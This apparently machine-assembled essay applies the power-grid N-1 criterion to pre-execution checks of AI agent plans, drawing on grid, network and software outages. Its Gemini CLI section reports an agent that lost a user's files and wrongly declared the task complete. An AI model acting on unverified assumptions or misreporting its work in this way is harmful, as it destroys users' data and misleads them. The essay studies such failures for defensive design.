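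A passing result was reliable only if its assumptions were true. Red Eléctrica (2025) states that its daily calculations always assumed that every generator met its legal obligations. Several large conventional generators did not, and according to Power Magazine, their reactive power reached the required value less than 75% of the time. An N-1 calculation removes one component and assumes that the others behave as modelled, so the same error would affect every case in a list of 1,000 contingencies. On the morning of the blackout, Red Eléctrica also decided, based on its security assessments, that it did not need to replace an unavailable generating unit in Andalusia.

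Red Eléctrica concluded that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion", and its detailed report counts the failures up to N-12. Some of the failures it counts separately were connected. The entries from N-7 to N-10 are generator trips that occurred within a second and a half as rising voltage reached one plant after another, so the later trips were to be expected after the first.

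At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, the Iberian grid lost one transformer, and it collapsed 27 seconds later. The grid probably did not meet the N-1 criterion at that moment, even if calculations showed that it did. However, the voltage was already rising and might have caused the collapse even without the loss of the transformer.

### What a steady-state list can and cannot represent

Contingency lists normally include events like the loss of the Granada transformer. An AC power flow can remove the transformer's 355 MW and 165 Mvar and calculate the voltage at which the grid would settle. The measured voltage at the substation rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV, which was below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV, so the outage would have passed a correctly calculated check.

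That limit left no margin for the next failure, because the rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The last readings near one of the Badajoz plants were between 430 and 434 kV. The state after the Granada trip would have failed a check against Portugal's limit of 420 kV, but even that limit would have given little warning. Albustami and Taha report that the voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, which puts it near 401 kV at 12:32:00. Adding the 6 kV rise from the trip gives about 407 kV, so a check of that outage at 12:32:00 would have passed under either limit.

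Most of the voltage rise in that minute did not come from a single outage. Plants followed their schedules, rooftop solar units dropped out and lines carried less current. The panel's steady-state models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of the increase, according to Albustami and Taha. A list of lost components doesn't include schedule changes, though someone could add them.

A steady-state calculation also ignores how long a remedy takes. Spain had unused shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to switch them by hand. In the last 38 seconds, only equipment that responds automatically could have helped. According to the section of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage exceeded 110% of its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European incident scale requires more than 30 seconds, so this did not count as a voltage violation.

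The relays that disconnected the plants often measured voltage somewhere other than the 400 kV grid. At Granada the relay was on the 220 kV side of the transformer, where the voltage was higher relative to its nominal value than on the 400 kV side. An operator who checked only the 400 kV grid would have seen an acceptable voltage. Similarly, E.ON's dispatchers in 2006 did not know the relay setting at the far end of their own line.

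Albustami and Taha tested whether a list of single events could still work if the calculation included relays and the first seconds after each event. They adapted a 2,000-bus test grid so that a cut in renewable output caused a similar collapse, then simulated 74 single events from the state before the cut. The events included plant trips, fast changes in output, load losses and the connection of lines. In the full simulation, 33 events caused at least one more plant to trip within two seconds. Their faster screening method flagged all 33, along with 11 harmless events, and cleared 25.

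In that grid, checking single events with a better calculation was enough to reveal the danger, without checking every combination of failures. This doesn't show that the same screen would have raised an alarm in Spain, because Albustami and Taha chose the conditions to produce a collapse. The method also needs data that operators may not have. On four other test grids, with only transmission-side measurements, it lacked enough data for 98% of the plants and could not clear any event. A pre-execution check should reject any plan it lacks the data to assess.

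Fast switching can also outpace control-room tools, which typically repeat their contingency analysis every five or ten minutes, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by the research institute EPRI. EPRI notes that staff made more than 100 manual switching actions that affected the voltage that morning, and that no public report identifies which tools the Spanish control room had. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's part in the blackout, paid for the review.

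### Common-cause and hidden failures

A common-cause failure, such as the loss of several lines in one storm, differs from a cascade, in which each loss causes the next. The Iberian blackout was both. Many plants controlled reactive power in the same way and had little margin before they disconnected, so the same rise in voltage threatened all of them, and each plant that tripped raised the voltage further for the others.

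N-1 depends on simultaneous failures being rare, and a shared cause makes them more common. If two circuits each fail once a year, independently, and take eight hours to repair, one will fail while the other is out about 2 × 8 / 8,760 = 0.0018 times a year, or once in 550 years. If the circuits hang on the same towers and one in 20 of each circuit's failures brings down both, the double loss happens about once in 20 years, 27 times as often, even though each circuit still fails only once a year.

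A hidden failure is a fault in protection equipment that shows only when the system is under stress. An overvoltage relay that is set too low can go unnoticed for years while the voltage stays well below the setting. When the voltage rises, the relay disconnects a healthy plant from a system that is already under stress. ENTSO-E lists many protection settings that broke the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Red Eléctrica gives the example of a solar plant in Cáceres whose owner reported a trip at less than 253 kV, a level that plants on the 220 kV grid must withstand for at least an hour.

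If an operator knows about a bad setting, the screen can include it by removing the plant whenever the simulated voltage passes that value. The screen can't include a setting nobody knows about, but ordinary incidents sometimes expose one. Between 11:04 and 11:09 on the morning of the blackout, the voltage recovered by about 30 kV at some substations, and two railway transformers near Zaragoza tripped. Red Eléctrica calls this a prelude to what could have happened elsewhere. The panel recommended that operators investigate every unexpected generator trip during normal operation, so that they find faulty settings before a major disturbance occurs.

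### Data centres in Virginia

An incident in the United States shows how a contingency list has to grow. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia led to the simultaneous loss of about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand. NERC described the sequence in a January 2025 incident review.

Equipment on the line failed, and the protection system repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, as it normally would after a passing fault such as a lightning strike. This caused six short voltage dips in under 90 seconds. Many data centres had backup systems that counted such dips. After three within a minute, these systems, rather than the grid company, disconnected the building from the grid and ran it on its own generators until someone switched it back by hand.

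Losing the line was a standard N-1 contingency, and the grid could easily manage without it. The usual list did not include the customers' response. Their backup systems followed similar counting rules, so one line fault removed as much demand as a large power station produces. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to switch off equipment that supported the voltage, but no blackout followed.

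NERC's review urged planners and operators to account for such losses. The new entry is unusual because it describes how a large number of separately owned buildings react to a disturbance, and the only failed grid equipment it includes is the original line. Nobody could have found it by checking an inventory of the grid company's assets.

### Weighing outages by probability

A long-standing alternative to N-1 gives each outage a weight. If p_c is the probability of contingency c during the period and L_c is the loss it would cause, for example in megawatt-hours of demand not served, then

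risk = the sum of p_c × L_c over all contingencies.

An operator accepts a state if the total is low enough, or chooses the plan with the lowest total. The total includes double losses that are likely or harmful enough to matter.

The best argument for this method is that N-1 screening can approve the more dangerous of two plans. Suppose plan A leaves a city on two lines for five minutes, and losing either would cause a blackout. If each line fails once a year on average, the risk of a blackout is about 1 in 53,000. Plan B lasts eight hours and leaves the grid able to survive any single loss, but the city would black out if two circuits on shared towers failed together. If that happens once in 20 years on average, the risk is about 1 in 22,000. N-1 screening rejects plan A and approves plan B, although plan B is more than twice as likely to cause a blackout.

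Defenders of the fixed rule reply that the comparison depends on a number nobody knows well. If the towers fail once in 60 years instead of once in 20, the risk of plan B falls to 1 in 66,000 and the order reverses. Twenty years of records without a tower failure would be compatible with either rate. N-1 needs no failure rates, so two engineers with the same list, ratings and grid data should reach the same verdict, and a regulator can repeat the calculation afterwards. Staff under time pressure also find it harder to justify breaking a fixed rule than to choose a conveniently low probability.

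The Iberian blackout gives some support to both sides. A probabilistic study that treated each generator's failures as independent would have multiplied small probabilities together and found the event practically impossible. This kind of blackout had also never happened, so there was no historical rate to use. But EPRI reports that overvoltage protection in Spain had frequently disconnected generation and demand before the blackout, and a method that used such records might have given the danger more weight than a list of equipment did.

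The two approaches work well together if probability helps determine what goes on the list and a fixed rule determines how each entry is handled. European rules are already close to this, since operators may have to include some common-cause losses but not unrelated simultaneous ones. In an automatic check on an agent, the fixed release rule also prevents the agent from getting a plan approved by supplying an optimistic probability.

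### Shared errors in an agent's plan

An agent's commands can also fail together. If a plan has ten commands, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, about 9.1% of plans will have exactly one failure and 0.4% will have more. A check that simulates each single failure therefore covers more than 95% of the plans with any failure. But suppose all ten commands rely on the same belief, such as which substation the agent is connected to, and that belief is wrong 1% of the time. Then only 1% of plans fail, but all ten commands fail in each of them, so the check covers none of them.

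Bad data can mislead both the agent and its checker. In the earlier city example, the safer order of commands leaves at most 90 MW on any line after a further loss, below the recorded rating of 100 MW. If the database overstates all the ratings and the true rating is 80 MW, the plan fails. Checking each contingency does not reveal the error, because every calculation uses the same database.

This danger has direct experimental support: errors in the records led both Xia's and Rafy's checkers to approve many unsafe commands.

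There is less evidence that different language models share blind spots. All four models in Konjicija and Peleš's experiment missed the same dangerous outage, but probably because they stopped too early in the same kind of ranked list. A shared tool or search method may therefore explain the miss at least as well as similarity between the models. If many agents run on one model, a mistake in that model could plausibly affect all their plans at once, and a single mistaken belief could likewise spread through several commands. How often either happens is unknown, and these grid experiments did not measure it.

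Part of the remedy is to add shared assumptions to the contingency list. For each belief or data source that several commands depend on, the checker would assume that it is wrong and simulate the whole plan again. In Spain, Red Eléctrica could have run its security analysis with the southern generators absorbing only as much reactive power as they had on recent days. For a plan with k steps, C ordinary contingencies and A shared assumptions, the number of calculations rises from k × (C + 1) to k × (C + A + 1), or to k × (C + 1) × (A + 1) if the checker also tests every ordinary contingency under every wrong assumption. With ten steps, 1,000 contingencies and five assumptions, that is 10,060 calculations without the combined tests and 60,060 with them.

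Someone still has to identify the assumptions and estimate how wrong each might be. A very pessimistic estimate would block safe plans, as Xia's voltage margins did. To detect an error that nobody has thought of, the checker needs evidence from outside the shared records, such as the customer meter readings in the same experiment.

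## Network traffic plans that must survive a link failure

The N-1 criterion also works for at least one kind of digital system, the private networks that large internet companies run between their data centres. Each link has a limited capacity, as a power line does. When a link fails, its traffic moves to other links and may overload them. In *Traffic Engineering with Forward Fault Correction* (2014), Liu, Kandula and colleagues showed how to plan traffic so that the remaining links can still carry it after a failure. They called the method forward fault correction (FFC).

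A central control program draws up a new traffic plan every five minutes. The plan limits how much data each flow (all the traffic from one switch to another) may send, and divides the flow among several fixed routes called tunnels. The program then sends the new settings to the switches. As with an agent's action plan, the commands exist before any of them runs.

If a link fails, the switch at the start of each affected flow moves the traffic to the remaining tunnels in the planned proportions. For example, a flow split 50%, 30% and 20% over three tunnels is split 62.5% and 37.5% over the first two if the third fails. Switches do this quickly but don't check whether the other links have room. In a real network with roughly 1,000 links, a link failed every 30 minutes on average. In a quarter of the single failures that Liu and colleagues simulated there, the worst-hit link received over 20%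 more traffic than it could carry.

### Reserving room for a failure

FFC guarantees that no link is overloaded after any combination of up to k faults. With k = 1, that is the N-1 criterion. Let b_f be the rate granted to flow f, a_f,t the capacity reserved for it on tunnel t, and c_e the capacity of link e. For link failures, the plan must satisfy two constraints:

for every link e: the sum of a_f,t over all tunnels that cross e ≤ c_e

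for every flow f and every combination of up to k failed links: the sum of a_f,t over the tunnels still working ≥ b_f

After a failure, a surviving tunnel carries b_f × a_f,t divided by the sum of the surviving reservations. The second constraint keeps that sum at or above b_f, so the tunnel carries at most a_f,t. The first constraint already reserves that much capacity on every link the tunnel uses.

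Suppose a flow has three tunnels that share no links, with 5 gigabits per second (Gbps) reserved on each. A nominal plan would let the flow send 15 Gbps, and losing one tunnel would push 7.5 Gbps onto each of the others. With k = 1, the flow may send only 10 Gbps, which still fits on two tunnels. The N-1 import limit for the city's three power lines is calculated the same way.

### Avoiding the list of combinations

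With 1,000 links and k = 3, there are about 167 million combinations of failures. Liu and colleagues put the number at over a billion, which is too high. The controller avoids listing every combination by considering only the worst case for each flow.

If a flow has six tunnels and no two share a link, three link failures can disable at most three of them. The worst case is losing the three with the largest reservations, so the flow survives every combination of three failures if the three smallest reservations add up to at least b_f. One constraint per flow therefore replaces the millions needed to cover each combination separately.

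The difficulty is that the controller is still choosing the reservations and can't know in advance which will be smallest. Liu and colleagues solved this with a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any set of numbers in order. Because the sequence is the same whatever the numbers are, each comparison of two unknowns x and y can go into the problem as a pair of equations:

2 × larger = x + y + |x − y|

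2 × smaller = x + y − |x − y|

Standard techniques turn the absolute value into linear constraints. The sorting can stop once it has found the few values needed, so the number of constraints grows roughly with n × k, where n is the number of components. On the large network, the strongest protection tested took 1.2 seconds to compute on an ordinary PC. Writing out every combination made the calculation take more than 12 hours.

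The method is exact for link failures when a flow's tunnels share no links. When tunnels do share links, the controller may reserve more than necessary but never too little. Screening a finished plan is easier because the reservations are already known, so the checker can sort them and add up the smallest ones.

### When a switch keeps its old settings

A second kind of fault occurs while the controller is carrying out the plan. It sends new settings, but a switch fails to apply them and keeps forwarding traffic by the old ones. A software bug, a failed remote call or a shortage of memory can cause this. Google reported that 0.1 to 1% of such updates failed, and Liu and colleagues saw a similar rate in their own tests. At 1%, a network with 100 switches would average one failure per plan.

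Every link still works in this case; the action itself has failed while the rest of the plan goes ahead. FFC handles it with a further constraint. For every link e and every set of up to k switches that fail to update:

new traffic from the updated switches + the most traffic the other switches could send ≤ c_e

A switch with old settings could send at most the larger of a_f,t and w′_f,t × b_f through each tunnel, where w′_f,t is the tunnel's share of the flow under those settings.

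In one example, the controller is meant to start a new flow of 10 units once two switches have moved other traffic out of its way. If the plan must tolerate one failed update, the new flow can have only 7 units, and if it must tolerate two, only 4. Once both switches have updated, the controller can raise the flow to 10 in the next period.

A more obvious precaution is to carry out the plan in stages and wait for each to succeed. This prevents overloads, but a single unresponsive switch can stall the whole update. In simulations with realistic delays and a 1% failure rate, 40% of staged updates had not finished after five minutes. Designing the stages to tolerate two failed switches made updates much faster. Even when switches were slow but never failed, the median update finished three times as fast.

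When the controller can't tell whether a switch applied its last settings, it leaves room for both possibilities and tries to bring the switch up to date before changing anything else on it. An agent could treat an unconfirmed command the same way, as long as it can predict both outcomes.

### Data loss and throughput

Liu and colleagues compared FFC with a controller that planned for no failures and replanned after each link or switch failure. They simulated the large network using its own traffic and failure records, and a second network based on Google's 12-site layout. The FFC plans tolerated one failed link and two failed switch updates.

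At half load, FFC carried almost as much traffic as the ordinary controller and cut data losses by a factor of 10 to 20. At full load, it carried over 90% as much and cut losses by a factor of 7 to 130. Most of the remaining losses occurred when more links or switches failed than the plan allowed for. The simulation overstates the absolute losses because its senders don't slow down when data is lost, whereas many real senders do.

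Prioritizing traffic reduces the throughput given up to protect against failures, because background transfers can use the capacity reserved for urgent traffic until a failure occurs. With priorities, total throughput at full load was nearly the same as without FFC, and urgent traffic lost almost no data. The losses were mostly in background traffic, which lost more data on the large network than it did without FFC.

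The strict rule can block useful repairs here, as it did on the 14-bus grid. Suppose three switches each send 7 units to a link with a capacity of 10. At least two of them must update to remove the excess, so no plan can meet a requirement to tolerate two failed updates. FFC drops that requirement for links that are already overloaded.

Protecting against more failures also takes more computation. According to *Taming Imbalance and Complexity in WAN Traffic Engineering* (2024), later methods reduce the computation by leaving out some failures based on each link's reliability.

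### Why the criterion transfers

FFC meets the same conditions as a power grid. Traffic that leaves one link must move to another or be dropped, so the controller can calculate where it will go. Each link has a numerical limit, and the operator can list the links and switches. Liu and colleagues also note that only a small fraction of components fail at any one time. A data network is in one respect easier to plan than a grid, because the controller chooses the routes, while electricity spreads over every available path.

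A data network is partly physical, since its links are cables, but the criterion also covers the switch that keeps its old settings, which may be purely a software fault. It works there because the fault has a known effect, which is that the switch does what it did before. Whether the criterion applies therefore depends on whether someone can list the failures, calculate the effect of each one and compare the result with a limit, not simply on whether the system is physical or digital.

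### Configurations written by language models

Network engineers also use verifiers, programs that calculate where traffic will go based on routers' configuration files. Researchers now apply them to configurations written by language models, but mostly for the case where nothing has failed.

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on repairing 231 faulty network configurations. A verifier checked whether each repair restored the intended behaviour, such as one router being able to reach a given set of addresses. The best model, GPT-5.2, fully repaired 25.5% of the configurations. The benchmark does not test link failures, so a repair that left a site depending on a single link could receive full marks. The paper calls testing them "currently premature" because models already struggle without them. That is a fair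 reason to omit link failures from a test of model ability, but not from a pre-execution check, where the verifier does the calculation regardless of the model's skill.

In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), agents could call a verifier while they worked. For GPT-5 mini, this cut the regression rate, a measure of how much working behaviour the repairs broke, from 4.4% to 1.3%, but it also lowered the share of faults fixed from 45.2% to 40.8%. The verifier used the same criteria as the final scoring, so the agent could check how its repair would score before submitting it. Those criteria covered only the nominal case, in which no link has failed.

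Other systems have the same gap. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that test proposed changes on a model of a network. The listed checks cover reachability, loops, traffic filters and service levels, but none removes a link. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) checks connections between neighbouring devices and reachability between selected endpoints. *NetArena* (2025) checks an agent's actions at every step, which can reveal an intermediate state that is already broken. It would still pass a state that a single failure could break, unless the task's constraints included failures.

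El Habbouli, Zhou and Huet (2026), in *An LLM-Based Framework for Intent-Driven Network Topology Design*, asked five models to design a 12-device network that could keep delivering video after a failure. They told the models to simulate single failures before answering. They then tested the designs by removing devices and links one at a time along the route to the server, skipping parts that the design could not duplicate, such as the client's own switch.

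Of the 70 designs for this network, 40 were complete and connected, but 26 of those lacked redundancy. A connectivity check with every link working would have accepted all 40. Telling the models to test for failures was therefore not a substitute for running the test. Two small open models produced 23 of the 26 designs without redundancy, while all five designs by Gemini 2.5 Flash were sound. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

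Verifiers can already check whether some networks would survive a link failure. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) used a coding agent to extend a verifier that treats link failures as unknowns in a logical formula, so it can check all of them together. One version took 0.16 seconds to prove that an 18-router network would stay connected after any single link failure. Another version could not finish the same check within 20 minutes until the agent rewrote it.

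A route that survives a failure may not have enough capacity. *ReWeave* (2025) gives an example in which a flow needs 1.2 times the capacity of a link, and after one failure all its remaining tunnels share one link. The destination is still reachable, but the link is overloaded. A full N-1 check therefore has to calculate loads, as FFC does, as well as check reachability.

### The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021

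On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about seven hours. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the outage to the system that manages capacity on its backbone, the fibre-optic network linking its data centres. A maintenance command meant to assess the available capacity disconnected the entire backbone, according to the company's explanation quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one.

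The disconnection caused a second failure. Facebook's DNS servers, which other computers use to find its services, could no longer reach the data centres. Communications of the ACM explains that the servers then withdrew the routes to themselves, so the rest of the internet could not find them even though they were still running. PBS's *Facebook blames massive outage on error during routine maintenance* reports that engineers had to make repairs on site, where security measures slowed them down. Employees were also locked out of their offices because the login system depended on Facebook.

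An accurate nominal simulation would have predicted the outage, because the command cut every backbone connection without any other component failing. The outage is therefore not evidence that an N-1 check catches more than a nominal-case check. FFC would not have helped, because no traffic plan can survive the loss of every link. Facebook's own checking tool failed, but Facebook has not disclosed the command or the bug, so outsiders can't tell what the tool missed.

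A checker can also fail because people bypass it or because it runs too early. Both happened in October 2025 at Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) report in *Azure Front Door* that the protection system blocked faulty configuration data before the first outage, on 9 October, but engineers later bypassed the system during a manual clean-up. On 29 October, different faulty data passed every health check because it crashed the servers only later, in a background task. By then the system had saved the faulty version as its "last known good" configuration, the copy meant for undoing bad changes.

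In its first statement on the second outage, quoted by InfoQ (2025), Microsoft said that a software defect had let deployments bypass the safety checks. The later account is more detailed and probably more accurate.

### Adding the checker to the list

A contingency list usually contains the parts of the system but omits the failure of the screening program itself, in which it approves a harmful command. Applying the strict N-1 rule to this failure would block every command capable of serious damage, including safe ones, because no one could rely on the check under that rule. The entry is more useful for deciding how much damage a single wrong approval could do.

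For Facebook, this entry would have raised the question of why a command for measuring capacity could disconnect the whole backbone. A separate limit on how many links any command may disconnect could have contained the damage, if the limit did not rely on the same audit tool. The entry also shows that recovery needs a way to reach the equipment when the main network is down and an old configuration that a new release can't overwrite.

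Microsoft applied similar reasoning in its repairs. Clean-up work must now pass the same checks as any other change, and servers finish processing a configuration before the rollout continues, so that faults appear within ten seconds. Microsoft also planned a separate process on each server that would try every new configuration first without handling customer traffic. After the outages, these precautions increased the time a change took to reach all servers from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes.

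Operators can also test the checker by regularly giving it plans it ought to reject while it is disconnected from the real system. If it approves one, it should stop releasing commands until someone has found the cause. The work on extending verifiers shows that a fixed set of test plans isn't enough. After the extended verifiers passed their initial tests, a second agent read the code and wrote new tests, which exposed further errors in most runs. Some errors occurred because the verifiers followed the published standard for a routing protocol, but the reference software compared two properties of a route in the opposite order.

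## The Gemini CLI file loss and the failure of a single step

In July 2025 Gemini CLI, a Google AI agent that writes and manages software by issuing typed commands, lost a user's files while moving them to a new folder. The agent tried to create the folder, apparently failed, and then moved the files as if the folder existed. No equipment is known to have broken down, so the loss appears to be a case of step failure.

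### The incident

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July 2025. The user, Anuraag Gupta, worked at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. According to Slashdot, he described himself as a product manager trying out "vibe coding", in which a person tells a model what software to build and lets it write the code. His own account is no longer online, but a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage includes long extracts.

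Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was in. It then tried to create the new folder alongside the old one and ran this command, in which the asterisk stands for every file and the two dots for the parent folder:

`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The asterisk does not match subfolders, so the agent found them still in place and tried to move them individually. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, the agent then listed the contents of the old folder, saw no files and declared the first stage of the work complete.

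Gupta could not find the new folder on his desktop and asked the agent to reverse the moves. It searched for a folder that had never existed, then replied that its command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had lost his data.

### What the log shows and what is inferred

The log shows the order of the commands, the empty source folder and the failed search, but how the files disappeared is an inference. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's explanation that Windows renames a file if the target of a `move` command does not exist. The first file would therefore have taken the name "anuraag_xyz project", and each later file would have replaced the one before it until only the last was left. Gupta added that he knew almost nothing about Windows commands and had written this part with the help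 of AI.

The `move` command does behave as he describes. It renames a file when the target is not an existing folder, according to tldr's short *move* reference page. Microsoft documents that `move` asks before overwriting a file unless it runs inside a batch script, which is a file of commands run in sequence. A batch script that moves files one at a time to a missing folder will therefore overwrite each file with the next, leaving only the last.

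It is less clear that this happened to Gupta's files. One Hacker News commenter wrote that `move *` stops with an error rather than put several files under one name. The command's help text, reproduced in Essential Books' *move*, supports this, since it allows for a new file name only when moving a single file. Another commenter noted that one file should have survived under the new name, but the output showed none. These objections leave the loss unexplained, because the files would still have been in the old folder if the command had stopped with an error. Gupta also labelled his log a PowerShell conversation, and in PowerShell, another Windows command program, `move` runs a different command.

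Nobody has established why the folder was missing either. One commenter suspected a safety restriction that confined the agent to its project folder. The best-supported claims are that the agent assumed the folder existed without checking, and that Gupta could not find his files afterwards.

### Screening a plan for step failures

To apply N-1 to a plan like this one, the contingency list has to include failures of the plan's own steps. In the network plans described earlier, one such failure is a switch that keeps its old settings. For a list of file commands, the check could work as follows.

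1. Run the whole plan on a copy of the files and record which contents are lost. Call this set K(0).
2. For each step i, take a fresh copy, leave out step i, run all the other steps and record the losses as K(i).
3. Reject the plan if any K(i) includes contents that are not in K(0).

A file's contents count as lost if they existed before the plan ran and no longer exist anywhere, under any name. Moving or renaming a file is not a loss. Comparing K(i) with K(0) allows for the deletions a plan is meant to make, but doesn't test whether they are a good idea.

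Suppose a batch script creates a folder P and then moves three files into it, one at a time. Screening these four steps takes five runs, one in which every step succeeds and one for the failure of each step. The results can be worked out from the documented behaviour of `move`.

| Step with no effect | Left in the old folder | Found at the destination | Contents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal case) | Nothing | Folder P with all three files | None |
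| 1. Create folder P | Nothing | One file named P, with the contents of data.csv | **notes.txt and code.py** |
| 2. Move notes.txt | notes.txt | Folder P with the other two files | None |
| 3. Move code.py | code.py | Folder P with the other two files | None |
| 4. Move data.csv | data.csv | Folder P with the other two files | None |

The plan passes the nominal case but fails the first step-failure case. It also passes each case in which one of the moves has no effect, because the limit here is only that no file contents disappear. The job is incomplete in those cases, but the data is safe.

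The second column also shows why Gemini's own check gave no warning. The old folder is empty whether the run works perfectly or destroys two files, so the agent had to look at the destination to tell the difference.

Adding one command after step 1 repairs the plan. The command tests whether P exists and is a folder, and stops the script if it isn't. If step 1 fails to create the folder, all three files stay where they were. If only the test has no effect, the folder exists and the moves succeed. The plan loses data only if the creation and the test both fail, which is outside the N-1 criterion. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta's analysis also found that this check was missing.

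Ending the target folder's name with a backslash would also have helped. Microsoft's example does this, and a commenter on frontpage showed that `move` then refuses to act if the folder is missing. The same commenter objected that nobody can be sure a model will type the backslash every time. A pre-execution check doesn't depend on that, because it runs the commands exactly as the agent wrote them. It would reject the script without the backslash and accept the script with it.

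An N-1 check can be run without knowing why a step might fail, which is useful here because the cause is uncertain, but that uncertainty also limits what the incident proves. If a safety restriction blocked the creation of the new folder, a dry run under the same restriction would have failed in the nominal case, and the N-1 check would have added nothing. If the cause was temporary, such as another program briefly locking the parent folder, the nominal run on a copy would have succeeded, and only the step-failure run would have revealed the danger. The incident is therefore good evidence for testing that the folder exists, but it may not show that an N-1 check catches more than a nominal-case check.

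Files are easier to simulate than a power grid in one respect, because a test copy can run the real commands instead of solving equations. But the copy must run on the same kind of system as the original. In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter tried to move three files to a missing folder on Linux with one command. The command failed and left the files in place. A Windows plan tested on a Linux copy could pass because no files were lost there, then destroy files on the real machine.

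The checker must also have read access to every location the plan writes to. Gemini told Gupta that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder, yet its `move` commands had sent his files outside that folder. A checker with the same restriction could not calculate K(i) and should reject the plan.

Many ordinary scripts have the same weakness as Gupta's. A script that copies a folder and then deletes the original is safe only if the copy worked. Another common script enters a temporary folder and then deletes everything in the current folder. If the first command has no effect, the second empties whatever folder the script started in. The check would reject both scripts, but the fixes are simple. The first script should compare the copy with the original before deleting the original, and the second should name the temporary folder in the delete command.

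The strongest practical objection is that the check may be too strict. It assumes that later commands run even after one fails, but many scripts stop at the first error. If the failed command reports its error correctly, such a script is safe as written, and the check would block it unnecessarily. For commands that report errors reliably, an operator could reasonably let the simulated script stop as the real one would. For a command that could destroy data, the stricter assumption seems better, because a false block can usually be fixed by adding one line to the script.

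### Other ways for a step to fail

A command can also have a partial effect. A copy may stop halfway because the disk is full, and a later command may then delete an original that was never fully copied. Gemini's `move *` also had a partial effect if it left the subfolders behind, but in that case the command worked as designed and the agent had misunderstood it. A command that handles m files in a fixed order can stop partway at m − 1 places, so a copy of 100 files has 99 possible partial results. Testing only one stop in the middle is a sensible way to limit the number of tests, but it could miss a case in which one particular file matters.

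Programs usually signal success with the number 0 and failure with some other number, and a script can stop when it receives anything but 0. This protects the files only if the number is correct, and terminal software has had bugs that returned 0 for commands that never ran. In the example, a script that stops on an error number protects the files if step 1 fails and returns an error number, but not if it fails and returns 0. Testing whether the folder exists protects them in both cases, because the test checks the disk instead of relying on the returned number.

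A third danger is that a command works but the reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and tries again, so the action happens twice. Suppose a batch script moves settings.txt to settings.old as a backup and then writes a new settings.txt. Running either command twice in a row does no harm. But if the agent sent both as one request and repeats the whole request, the second move overwrites the backup with the new settings, and the original is lost. The check must therefore repeat whatever the agent would resend as a unit, not only single commands.

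With n steps and F types of failure, the number of runs is

runs = n × F + 1

A plan with 20 steps and four failure types (no effect, partial effect, false report and repetition) needs 81 runs. Covering every pair of failures would add 190 × 4² = 3,040 runs. Some runs are duplicates, since a false report of success is the same as no effect unless the plan uses the report.

The checker can save work by storing the state after each step of the nominal run. To simulate the failure of step 15, it starts from the stored state after step 14. For the no-effect cases, this lowers the number of commands executed from n² to n(n + 1)/2, or from 400 to 210 for 20 steps. The checker also needs to test for losses only at the end of each run, because destroyed contents stay destroyed unless a later command recreates them. A grid check has to screen every intermediate state, since an overload can disappear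 at the next step.

### Plans that tolerate faults

*Fault Tolerant Planning* (Jensen, Veloso and Bryant, 2004) formalised a similar requirement two decades before this incident. It separates the normal outcome of each action from its rare, faulty outcomes. A plan tolerates k faults if it reaches its goal in every execution with at most k faults. The case k = 1 is the closest equivalent of the N-1 criterion.

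The definition is stricter than the file check because it requires the plan to reach its goal, not just avoid damage. It is also more permissive because the plan may react to what happens. For example, the plan can create the folder, check for it, create it again if it is missing, and only then move the files. If at most one fault can occur, the second attempt always works. In grid operators' terms, the definition describes corrective security, while the file check is preventive.

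Finding such a plan is hard in theory, but for a fixed k it is no harder than ordinary planning. Ordinary planning is PSPACE-complete, which means that a computer can solve it with an amount of memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, although it may need an enormous amount of time. To see why a few faults do not change this, write V(s, j) for the statement that the goal is reachable from state s despite up to j further faults. V(s, j) is true if

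- some sequence of actions leads from s to the goal when nothing fails, and
- V(s′, j − 1) is true for every state s′ that a fault during one of those actions could produce.

The second condition calls the same test again with one fault fewer, so the tests are nested at most k deep and need little extra memory. If any number of actions can fail, this argument no longer holds and the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time provably grows exponentially. Domshlak (2013) analysed the complexity of fault-tolerant planning and showed how to translate such problems into a form that ordinary planning software can handle.

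Checking a fixed list of commands is far easier than finding one. If each step either works or has no effect, a 20-step plan needs 21 runs to cover up to one failure, 211 to cover up to two, and 1,351 to cover up to three.

A common-cause failure can still defeat a plan that relies on retrying. If a safety restriction stopped Gemini from creating the folder, a second attempt would have failed for the same reason.

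### Agents with broken tools

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, built the difference between temporary and lasting failures into a test of AI agents. They started from existing tests in which an agent handles tasks such as customer-service requests by calling tools, for example a function that looks up an order. They then put software between the agent and its tools that makes some calls fail, and assigned tasks to one of three scenarios:

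- the original route still works, so retrying can succeed;
- one route is blocked for the whole task, but another tool can do the same job;
- every route is blocked, and the agent should stop and hand the case to someone else.

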